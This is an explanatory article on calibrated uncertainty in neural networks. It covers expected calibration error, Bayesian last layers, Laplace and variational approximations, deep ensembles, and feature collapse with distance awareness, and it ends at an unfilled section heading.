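# Last-layer and sparse Gaussian-process uncertainty in deep networks, and whether it improves decisions about when to trust them

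## What is calibrated uncertainty, and what does a Gaussian process add to a network?

A neural network that classifies images assigns a probability to every class in its training data and outputs the most probable class. It can assign a high probability to the wrong class, especially when an input is unlike its training data. Researchers therefore study how reliable these probabilities are and how to improve them with little extra computation. One family of methods treats the last layer of a trained network, or a simplified version of the whole network, as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives error bars for its predictions.

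Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits. It misclassified only 0.51% of the test digits, and its confidence, the probability it assigned to the digit it chose, averaged 99.1%. When they gave it images of handwritten letters, its confidence still averaged 82.1%, even though no digit is the right answer for a letter, apart from look-alikes such as O and 0. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, found almost the same average confidence in their own network, with 99.5% on digits and 82.2% on letters.

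Part of the cause is how such networks compute probabilities. The network produces one score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_l e^{f_l(x)}$. Most networks of this type use the ReLU activation, $\max\{0, t\}$, which makes every score a piecewise linear function of the input. Hein and colleagues proved that when an input is moved away from the origin along a straight line, the highest probability approaches 1 in almost every direction, under a mild condition that trained networks can be expected to meet. This happens because, beyond some distance, the line stays inside a single linear piece, where the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance. The theorem does not directly cover real images, because pixel values have a limited range, but it does describe the tendency. When the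 researchers multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor, the digit network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of only 1.5.

### Calibration and its limits

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outputs for one input, or a probability density if the output is numerical, such as tomorrow's temperature. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Test predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. A network that is 80% confident in every prediction and right on 32% of them would have an ECE of 0.48.

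Calibration by itself is a weak requirement. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose a dry day for a wedding. A second forecaster announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. These forecasts also average 30% and are perfectly calibrated, but they separate days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely. Similarly, a classifier that is right on 60% of inputs and assigns 60% confidence to all of them has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) make a related point in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, where they call calibration "orthogonal" to accuracy because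 a network can have either one without the other.

Calibration also depends on the population of inputs. A model could assign any probabilities to inputs that never occur in the test population and keep its score, because those inputs do not enter the average. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a skin-disease classifier on 100 photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The classifier got 96 right, with an ECE of 0.02, although one of the four errors carried a recorded probability of 1.00. Every photograph showed urticaria, shingles or cellulitis, the only three diagnoses the classifier can give. The ECE therefore doesn't indicate how confident it would be on a patient with a fourth disease.

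A network can be much worse calibrated on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, trained a network to recognise 21 categories of healthy and diseased leaves from photographs taken against plain backgrounds. On new photographs of the same kind, it was right 99.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.002. On 2,081 field and internet photographs of the same 21 categories, it was right 32% of the time with an average confidence of 80%, and the ECE rose to 0.48.

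Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides all of a network's scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. When Xiang and colleagues chose the constant on the plain-background photographs, the ECE in the field fell only to 0.44. Choosing it on 199 labelled field images brought the ECE down to 0.37. Earlier, Pampari (2020) found in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that even minimal changes in the input distribution can destroy calibration. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019) also found, in a large comparison titled *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, that such corrections fall short on shifted data.

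Because a single constant lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, improving calibration on one may worsen it on the other. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that across 420 models and eight tasks, better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on familiar data. For a single network, the most effective remedy was to add a few unrelated images of textures to the data used for the correction, but this also worsened calibration on familiar data. Avoiding this trade-off requires an uncertainty estimate that rises on unfamiliar inputs and stays low on familiar ones.

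### Noise and ignorance

That requirement depends on a distinction between two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce only the second. A fair coin and a bent coin that nobody has tossed may both warrant a 50% probability of heads. A thousand tosses of each would leave the forecast for the fair coin at 50% but might move the one for the bent coin to 70%. For the leaf classifier, two diseases that look identical in a photograph create aleatoric uncertainty, and a crop missing from the training set creates epistemic uncertainty.

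A single predictive distribution cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since a prediction of 50% could reflect randomness in the outcome or the model's lack of knowledge. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) explains that representing epistemic uncertainty requires a second level, either a distribution over candidate predictors or a set of them. An ordinary network, with one fixed value for each weight, provides only one candidate.

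### From linear regression to a Gaussian process

Bayesian linear regression is the simplest model that keeps many candidate weight settings. Linear regression predicts an output as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from the input. An ordinary fit picks one value for each weight. The Bayesian version starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Each observation then raises the probability of weight settings that predicted it well and lowers that of the rest. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The model's prediction is the average of the predictions from all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

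The less the data constrain the relevant combination of weights, the more predictions differ across the weight settings that remain plausible, and the wider the error bars. This spread is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The noise variance, which is added to it, is the aleatoric part.

The activations of a deep network's last hidden layer can serve as the features, because the output layer already combines them linearly. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, describe this as a compromise, because exact Bayesian inference is intractable over all the network's weights but has a closed form over the output weights alone, given a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. Classification needs an approximation even for a linear model. For two classes, a Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values, softens the trained network's prediction,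 according to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020).

A Gaussian process gives the same kind of prediction without using weights. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel specify it completely. The kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs, that is, how strongly knowing one value affects the prediction of the other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2)$, which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

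After a single noiseless observation at $x = 0$, the standard deviation of the function's value at a distance $r$ is $\sqrt{1 - e^{-r^2}}$. It is 0 at the observation, 0.47 at a distance of 0.5, 0.80 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 1, the prior value, at a distance of 3. Far from the data, the model's predictions return to the prior. Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers whose scores are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from those points, these classifiers' predictions approach equal probability for every class, the opposite of what happens in a ReLU network.

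Bayesian linear regression turns out to be a Gaussian process too. Write the features of an input as a vector $\phi(x)$ and the function as $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, with a Gaussian prior on the weights that has mean zero and variance $\alpha$ for each weight independently. The values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs are linear combinations of the same Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian, as the definition requires. Their covariance is

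$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) f(x')] = \phi(x)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[w w^\top]\, \phi(x') = \alpha\, \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x').$$

The kernel for two inputs is proportional to the dot product of their feature vectors. In a network with a Gaussian prior on its output weights, training the hidden layers therefore amounts to learning a kernel, which the Gaussian process uses to compute error bars. The quality of those error bars depends on the features, because the network's kernel compares only the features that the hidden layers compute, whereas the squared exponential kernel compares the inputs directly.

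The TensorFlow tutorial *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP* trains a network to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points, then tests it on a third cluster that was absent from training and lies off to one side. The plain network confidently assigns the third cluster to one of the two known classes, because its uncertainty depends only on distance from the boundary between them. The tutorial then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the hidden layers, and the predicted probability moves towards 50% for points far from the training data.

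### The cost of exact inference

One reason Gaussian processes did not simply replace networks is the amount of computation they require. The kernel values between all pairs of $N$ training points form an $N \times N$ matrix $K$. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the mean prediction at a new input $x_*$ is $k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$, where $k_*$ holds the kernel values between $x_*$ and the training points and $y$ holds the training outputs. Computing the error bars requires the same inverse. Standard methods take on the order of $N^3$ operations. For a million data points, that is about $10^{18}$ operations, and storing the matrix alone would take 8 terabytes in double precision.

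One way to reduce the computation is to use a finite set of features. If $M$ features generate the kernel, an $M \times M$ matrix over the weights can hold all the information in the data about the function. Ober and Rasmussen say the computation then scales as $N + M^3$ instead of $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of data points. Their networks had 50 units in the last hidden layer, so $M$ was 51 including the constant term, and $M^3$ was about 133,000 regardless of the size of the dataset.

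The alternative, called a sparse Gaussian process, keeps the original kernel and approximates the posterior instead. It summarises the fitted process by its values at a small set of $M$ inputs, the inducing points, and uses the kernel to predict values elsewhere from these. The standard versions take on the order of $NM^2$ operations, so for a million data points, a thousand inducing points would reduce the number of operations from $10^{18}$ to about $10^{12}$. The approximation is accurate only if the inducing points cover the parts of the input space where the function varies.

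### Deep ensembles, the usual rival

Both routes compete with deep ensembles, which involve no Gaussian process. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed the method to estimate uncertainty, trained every network on the full dataset because giving each one a random resample made the results worse. They recommended five networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

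Disagreement among an ensemble's members serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give a leaf a 50% chance of blight, the average is 50% and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is entirely epistemic because it comes from not knowing which network to believe.

The compute and memory a deep ensemble needs grow in proportion to its number of members, so five networks take five times the training and memory, and five passes for every prediction. Even so, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deep ensembles are widely regarded as the empirical state of the art. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction was used with them.

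Ensembles also have limits. In the TensorFlow example, an ensemble of ten blurred the boundary between the two crescents but remained insensitive to distance from the training data. In the leaf study, five related networks, corrected on field images, brought the ECE in the field down to 0.06. Yet every method Xiang and colleagues tried, including this one, was wrong on at least 51% of the predictions left after roughly the least confident fifth were set aside. Much like the forecaster who announces 30% every day, the ensemble had low calibration error but did little to separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

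Uncertainty estimates inform two kinds of decision. The first is whether to reject a prediction, for example by passing a photograph to a plant pathologist when confidence falls below a threshold. Either kind of uncertainty is a reason to reject, since an error is equally harmful whether noise or ignorance caused it. The second is what to explore, a decision faced by a reinforcement-learning agent, which is a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent learns more from a slot machine that nobody has played than from one with erratic but well-documented payouts. Exploration therefore requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty in particular, because an agent that mistakes noise for ignorance will keep playing the erratic machine.

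## How does a Bayesian last layer compute its error bars?

In a Bayesian last layer, only the network's output weights have a probability distribution, and the hidden-layer weights stay fixed. When the network predicts a number, an exact formula gives the error bars. For class predictions, researchers use either a Laplace approximation, which they can add after training, or variational inference, which learns the distribution over the output weights by gradient descent.

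### The neural linear model

The regression version goes by the name neural linear model. It treats each output as $y = w^\top \phi(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the features and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The output weights $w$ have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\alpha$ for each weight. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row of features per training point, and $Y$ the vector of training outputs. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the training outputs, so the logarithm of the posterior is

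$$\log p(w \mid Y) = -\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Y - \Phi w \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

This expression is quadratic in $w$, which means that the posterior is Gaussian. The quadratic terms give the inverse of its covariance $V$, and setting the gradient to zero gives its mean $\bar w$:

$$V^{-1} = \frac{1}{\alpha} I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top \Phi, \qquad \bar w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} V \Phi^\top Y.$$

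For a new input with features $\phi_*$, the predictive distribution is Gaussian with mean $\bar w^\top \phi_*$ and variance $\sigma^2 + \phi_*^\top V \phi_*$. The first term of the variance is aleatoric and the second is epistemic.

Suppose a network has two features, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and all four training points have the features (1, 0). Then $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is diag(4, 0). Dividing by 0.25 and adding the prior term gives $V^{-1}$ = diag(17, 1), so $V$ = diag(1/17, 1).

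| Features of the new input | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/17 ≈ 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| (2, 0) | 4/17 ≈ 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second feature is zero at every training point, so the data give no information about the second weight and its variance stays at the prior value of 1. At (2, 0), the prediction depends only on the first weight, which the data constrain well, but doubling the feature doubles the effect of any error in that weight and quadruples the variance. At (10, 0), the epistemic variance would be 5.9, well above the prior value. With a squared exponential kernel, by contrast, the variance levels off at the prior value far from the data.

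The last row of the table shows that when every feature is zero, the epistemic variance is zero however unfamiliar the input is, because the output is zero for any choice of weights. A constant feature of 1, which most networks include, keeps the variance above zero. In a related problem called feature collapse, the hidden layers map an unfamiliar input to (1, 0), so it gets the same small variance as the training points.

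The formula for $V$ does not include the training outputs. If the features and the two variances are fixed, erratic outputs therefore produce the same error bars as regular ones. The outputs can affect the error bars only through the noise variance, the prior variance or the features, so how researchers choose these matters a great deal.

### Training the features

The simplest procedure is to train the network normally, discard its output weights and fit a Bayesian linear regression on the features it has learned. Ober and Rasmussen point out that this training does not encourage features that help with uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if one feature already predicts the training outputs well, adding a second that distinguishes new inputs from old ones would do little to reduce the training error.

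The second procedure trains the hidden layers to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training outputs averaged over all output weights under the prior. For $N$ training points, its logarithm is

$$\log p(Y) = -\tfrac{1}{2} Y^\top C^{-1} Y - \tfrac{1}{2}\log |C| - \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi, \qquad C = \alpha\Phi\Phi^\top + \sigma^2 I.$$

Here $C$ is the kernel matrix of the equivalent Gaussian process plus the noise variance. The first term rewards features that fit the data, and the second penalises models that spread their probability over many possible outputs. The penalty works well when a model has only a few values to choose, such as $\alpha$ and $\sigma^2$, but a network also has many hidden weights.

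Suppose the hidden layers find $M$ features that reproduce all $N$ training outputs exactly, with $M$ smaller than $N$. At least $N - M$ eigenvalues of $C$ then equal $\sigma^2$. As $\sigma^2$ shrinks, the first term stays finite while $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log|C|$ grows without limit, so maximizing the objective drives the noise variance toward zero. Ober and Rasmussen warn of this tendency and added a penalty on large hidden weights to counter it. As the noise variance approaches zero, the epistemic variance does too, because $V^{-1}$ contains $1/\sigma^2$. If the noise variance in the example fell from 0.25 to 0.0025, the epistemic variance at (1, 0) would fall from 1/17 to 1/1601.

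The marginal likelihood is also awkward to maximise, because $C$ links all the training outputs and each gradient step needs the whole dataset. In *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, Fiedler and Lucia (2023) avoided a computationally demanding matrix inversion by treating the mean output weights as extra variables to optimise, instead of solving for them at every step. They proved that this leaves the optimum unchanged, so the risk of overfitting remains.

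The third procedure also maximises the marginal likelihood but puts a prior on the noise variance. Ober and Rasmussen used an inverse-gamma prior, which makes the collapse less likely because it assigns very little probability to values near zero. Inference remains exact, and the predictive distribution becomes a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian when data are scarce. With six degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.45 scale units either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a Gaussian. The model can overfit again if the prior's parameters are also chosen to maximise the marginal likelihood. Ober and Rasmussen obtained their best results with this procedure, although every version with two hidden layers needed careful tuning on at least one dataset.

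### The Laplace approximation for classifiers

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities, which makes the logarithm of the posterior no longer quadratic in the weights. The Laplace approximation replaces it with the quadratic function that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The result is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. For two classes, its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

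$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\alpha} I + \sum_n p_n (1 - p_n)\, \phi_n \phi_n^\top,$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the trained network assigns to the first class for training point $n$. This is the regression formula with $p_n(1-p_n)$ in place of $1/\sigma^2$. A training point with a probability of 50% contributes a factor of 0.25, and one with a probability of 99% contributes only 0.0099. If the four points in the example each had a probability of 99%, the variance of the first weight would be 0.96, barely below its prior value of 1. When a network is very confident on its training data, the prior variance therefore has a large influence on the error bars.

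The next step is to average the predicted probability over this Gaussian. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, used a standard approximation that divides the trained network's score by a factor that grows with its variance:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\bar w^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma \phi}}.$$

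A score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98% if its variance is zero, 86% if the variance is 10, and 65% if the variance is 100. The division never changes the sign of the score, so the predicted class stays the same and the network keeps its accuracy. For more than two classes, *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) divides each class's score by its own factor before applying the softmax. These factors may differ, so the predicted class can change.

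The method adds little computation. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Kristiadi and colleagues fitted the last-layer approximation to a trained network in 23 seconds. Predictions for the test set then took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain network. A Laplace approximation over all layers took 100 seconds for the same predictions, even when simplified to ignore correlations between weights.

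### Confidence far from the data

As the previous section explained, moving an input away from the origin drives a plain ReLU network's confidence towards 100% in almost every direction. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the output weights stops this for two classes. Multiply an input by a growing factor $\delta$. Beyond some point, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to $\delta$, and so does the score $\bar w^\top\phi$. The standard deviation of the score grows in proportion to $\delta$ as well, and it appears in the denominator of $z$. The ratio therefore settles at a constant, and the limiting confidence is at most

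$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\lVert \bar w \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the output weights in the direction that the data constrain most.

The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but not one near 50%. If the weight vector has length 1 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1, the bound is 83%. If the length is 5 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01, then $b$ is about 80 and the bound is almost exactly 100%. More training data generally reduces $\lambda_{\min}$, which weakens the guarantee. The theorem also applies only as inputs are scaled towards infinity, so it does not cover an ordinary photograph of an unknown object.

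A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance by rewarding accurate probabilities on familiar validation data and high uncertainty on images of random noise. In networks that distinguished two similar digits, mean confidence on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100 fell from 100% to 67.5%, but confidence on real digits also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4%. The test somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because noise images had also been used to set the prior variance.

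With more than two classes, the results were less consistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer approximation reduced a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but a network trained on all ten digits remained 99.9% confident. A Laplace approximation over all layers, with a richer covariance, reduced the digit network's confidence to 55.6%. On handwritten letters, a more realistic test for a digit network, the last-layer version reduced confidence from 82.3% to 70.2%. Eschenhagen and colleagues later extended the theory to several classes, but a limit on confidence can still be too close to 100% to be useful, as it was for the digit network.

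The approximation can also make a classifier underconfident. *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) applied it to a digit classifier that was right 98% of the time and measured an expected calibration error of 0.75, which implies an average confidence of about 23%. A prior variance that is too large would produce this pattern.

Even with a well-chosen prior, the method describes only one set of trained weights. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists two limitations of the method's construction: the posterior has a single Gaussian peak, and the features have no uncertainty. Eschenhagen and colleagues partly addressed both by fitting a last-layer Gaussian to each network in a deep ensemble. The networks have different features, so averaging their predictions includes some uncertainty about the features, but this requires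 training several networks.

### Variational Bayesian last layers

In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) train the hidden weights together with a Gaussian distribution $q(w)$ over the output weights, adjusting its mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$ by gradient descent. The training objective is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Optimizing the marginal likelihood itself requires a full pass through the data at each step, but the bound is a sum over training points plus one term for the prior, so training can use small batches.

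For regression, the bound requires the average squared error over all output weights drawn from $q$. That average equals the squared error at the mean weights plus the variance of the prediction, $\phi^\top S \phi$, so no random sampling is necessary. Per training point, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left[ \log \mathcal{N}(y_n \mid \bar w^\top \phi_n, \sigma^2) - \frac{\phi_n^\top S \phi_n}{2\sigma^2} \right] - \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p).$$

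The first term is the usual measure of fit. The second penalises uncertainty at the training points, which reduces $S$ in the directions that the data cover. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q$ and the prior $p$, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. It prevents $S$ from shrinking to zero. In directions without any data, only this term affects $S$, so the variance there stays at its prior value. The term is weighted by $1/N$, so the prior matters less as the dataset grows.

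In the earlier example, let $s$ be the variance of the first weight. Summed over the four training points, the second term contributes $-8s$, and the KL term contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}(s - \log s)$ plus a part that does not depend on $s$. The sum is largest at $s = 1/17$, the exact posterior variance. Only the KL term depends on the second weight's variance, so the best value for that variance is 1. Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* that, for fixed features, the best $q$ is always exactly the posterior from Bayesian linear regression.

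The bound therefore equals the marginal likelihood once $q$ has reached its optimum, so maximising it over the hidden weights carries the same risk of overfitting. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that one might expect this problem, but report that the randomness of small-batch training prevents it in practice. They also guard against it by penalising large hidden weights and putting a prior on the noise variance.

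For classification, each class $k$ has its own Gaussian, with mean $\bar w_k$ and covariance $S_k$. The average logarithm of the softmax probability has no closed form, so Harrison and colleagues replace it with a simpler lower bound. Leaving out an optional noise term, the part of the objective that depends on the data is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left[ \bar w_{y_n}^\top \phi_n - \log \sum_k \exp\!\left( \bar w_k^\top \phi_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi_n^\top S_k \phi_n \right) \right].$$

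This is the ordinary classification objective with half of each score's variance added inside the exponential. Unlike the regression bound, it is not exact at the optimum. For two classes whose scores both have mean 0 and variance 4, the logarithm of the sum is 2.7, whereas the average it replaces is about 1.3. The gap grows with the variance, so the bound penalises uncertainty more than the exact objective would. But training with it needs no sampling. To predict, the network computes the features once and then averages the softmax probabilities over samples of the output weights, which takes little compute.

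Harrison and colleagues also describe a version that models each class's features as a Gaussian distribution, and a way to fit $q$ after training, with the features frozen. Either way, computing the variance $\phi^\top S\phi$ takes about $M^2$ operations for a last hidden layer with $M$ units, since $S$ is an $M \times M$ matrix. For one output, this is negligible compared with the rest of the network. In a classifier, using a full covariance matrix for each class multiplies the number of operations by the number of classes. With 1,280 features, a constant term and 1,000 classes, these matrices would contain 1.6 billion entries. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix reduces this to 1.3 million, but discards the correlations between weights.

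### Updating the last layer as data arrive

Because $V^{-1}$ is a sum over training points, a new observation with features $\phi$ adds $\phi\phi^\top/\sigma^2$ to it. In the example, the first entry of $V^{-1}$ starts at 1 and becomes 5, 9, 13 and then 17. The update takes on the order of $M^2$ operations and doesn't require the earlier data.

Brunzema and colleagues used this quick update in Bayesian optimisation, where a model chooses each trial in a search for the best settings of an expensive experiment. Retraining the whole network after every trial would be slow, but the quick update changes only the output weights and cannot add features that the new data require. They therefore retrained the network only when it had assigned a low probability to the latest result, and otherwise updated only the last layer. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional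 Bayesian optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It maintains several models with Bayesian last layers and, between rounds of fine-tuning, gives more weight to those that predicted the latest result well.

With repeated updating, every observation adds to $V^{-1}$ and none is removed, so after enough data the covariance is close to zero and the model behaves like a plain network. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding a small variance $\tau$ to every weight before each batch, as if the correct weights drifted over time. If each batch adds precision $\lambda$ to a weight, its variance settles near $\sqrt{\tau/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\tau = 0.0001$, this is about 0.001, whereas without the added variance it would fall to 0.000001 after 10,000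 batches.

Their classifier divides all the scores for an input by $\sqrt{1 + \tau\lVert\phi\rVert^2 + \phi^\top\Sigma\phi}$. This divisor grows when the input's features are unfamiliar, whereas temperature scaling uses the same divisor for every input. All classes share one covariance matrix, so the matrix does not grow with the number of classes. The resulting variance is better understood as a tuned measure of how unusual an input's features are than as a strict posterior, because in the tests with frozen features, the updates passed over the same training images repeatedly and $\tau$ was chosen by a search on validation data.

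### Beyond Gaussian outputs and fixed features

The regression methods so far predict a single bell curve, which describes some outcomes poorly. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, gives the example of how long people watch a recommended video. If half the viewers leave immediately and half watch to the end, the best-fitting bell curve is centred on the middle of the video, where nobody stops. Their method keeps the Gaussian over the output weights but has the network predict either several quantiles of the outcome or probabilities for a series of intervals. Both versions can represent two peaks, and neither requires sampling during training.

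Approximating a network's output as Gaussian can make rare, extreme outcomes seem far too unlikely. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) modelled the size of French motor insurance claims using a network with a distribution over the weights of its last hidden ReLU layer and fixed output weights. They computed the exact distribution of the output with characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of probability densities. For drivers with a poor claims record, the Gaussian approximation gave a probability of a claim above €80,000 that was about $10^8$ times smaller than the fitted model's exact prediction. The exact method assumes that the units in the layer vary independently, which Thompson and colleagues consider its greatest limitation, particularly for uncertainty on unfamiliar data.

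Villecroze and colleagues questioned the Gaussian prior. A deep ensemble places all its probability on a few sets of weights that fit the data well, which one can interpret as a very strong prior learned from the data. As a compromise, they learned a flexible distribution over the output weights with a normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes a Gaussian. When the prior and posterior are both learned, the best solution makes them identical and the KL term becomes zero. Nothing in the objective then keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single point, so the method relies on the flow's invertibility to preserve some spread. It performed about as well as other methods that use similar compute, but not consistently better, and worse than ensembles.

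Researchers disagree about how much a Bayesian last layer loses by ignoring uncertainty in the hidden layers. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that last layers underestimate epistemic uncertainty. They add information about how the output responds to changes in all of the network's weights, and prove that the resulting variances are never smaller than those of a standard last layer. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), however, compares last-layer models with models that include every weight and finds no loss in the quality of the uncertainty. The two results may be compatible, since larger variances are not necessarily more accurate. A larger prior variance can also widen a last layer's error bars, although it cannot give different error bars to two inputs that have the same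 features.

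## Why can a last layer miss an unfamiliar input, and what prevents it?

Training favours features that separate the known classes, so an unfamiliar input can end up with the same features as a familiar one. For example, a network can learn to tell photographs of tomatoes from photographs of cucumbers by colour alone, so it may give a red fire engine the same features as a tomato. This is called feature collapse. The last layer computes its error bars from the features, so they can't show that the fire engine is unfamiliar. In the earlier numerical example, an unfamiliar input with features (1, 0) gets an epistemic variance of only 1/17.

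van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, produced the effect in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the plane onto a single line, and a point that lay well away from both clusters ended up on top of one of them.

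The training loss helps explain why a last layer can miss an unfamiliar input. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that a classifier can keep reducing its loss by pushing the classes further apart. This stretches the feature space along the few directions that separate the classes, and differences in all other directions become negligible by comparison.

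### Distance awareness

Such a network lacks a property that the same group named distance awareness in an earlier paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020). A model is distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as the predictive variance, rises with the distance between an input and the training data. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel is distance aware, but a plain classifier's confidence depends instead on the input's distance from the boundary between classes. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues recommend using distance from the boundary to find ambiguous cases among familiar inputs, and distance from the training data when the inputs may change and errors have serious consequences.

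The formal definition doesn't fully capture the idea. The 2020 version uses the average squared distance from an input to all the training inputs. If half the training inputs sit at 0 and half at 10, this average is 25 at the empty midpoint and 50 at either cluster, so a model that met the definition would be least uncertain in the gap. The 2022 version drops the square, which makes the average 5 at both the midpoint and the clusters. A Gaussian process has higher variance in the gap, which is better than either version requires.

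A deep network becomes distance aware if it meets two conditions. Its output layer must respond to distance between features, which a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel does, and its hidden layers must roughly preserve the distance between inputs. If $h(x)$ denotes the features of $x$, the hidden layers should satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

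for every pair of inputs, with $L_1$ greater than zero. With $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 2$, for example, two inputs at a distance of 10 have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower limit rules out feature collapse. The upper limit stops small disturbances, such as noise in the pixels, from moving the features far.

### The minimax argument

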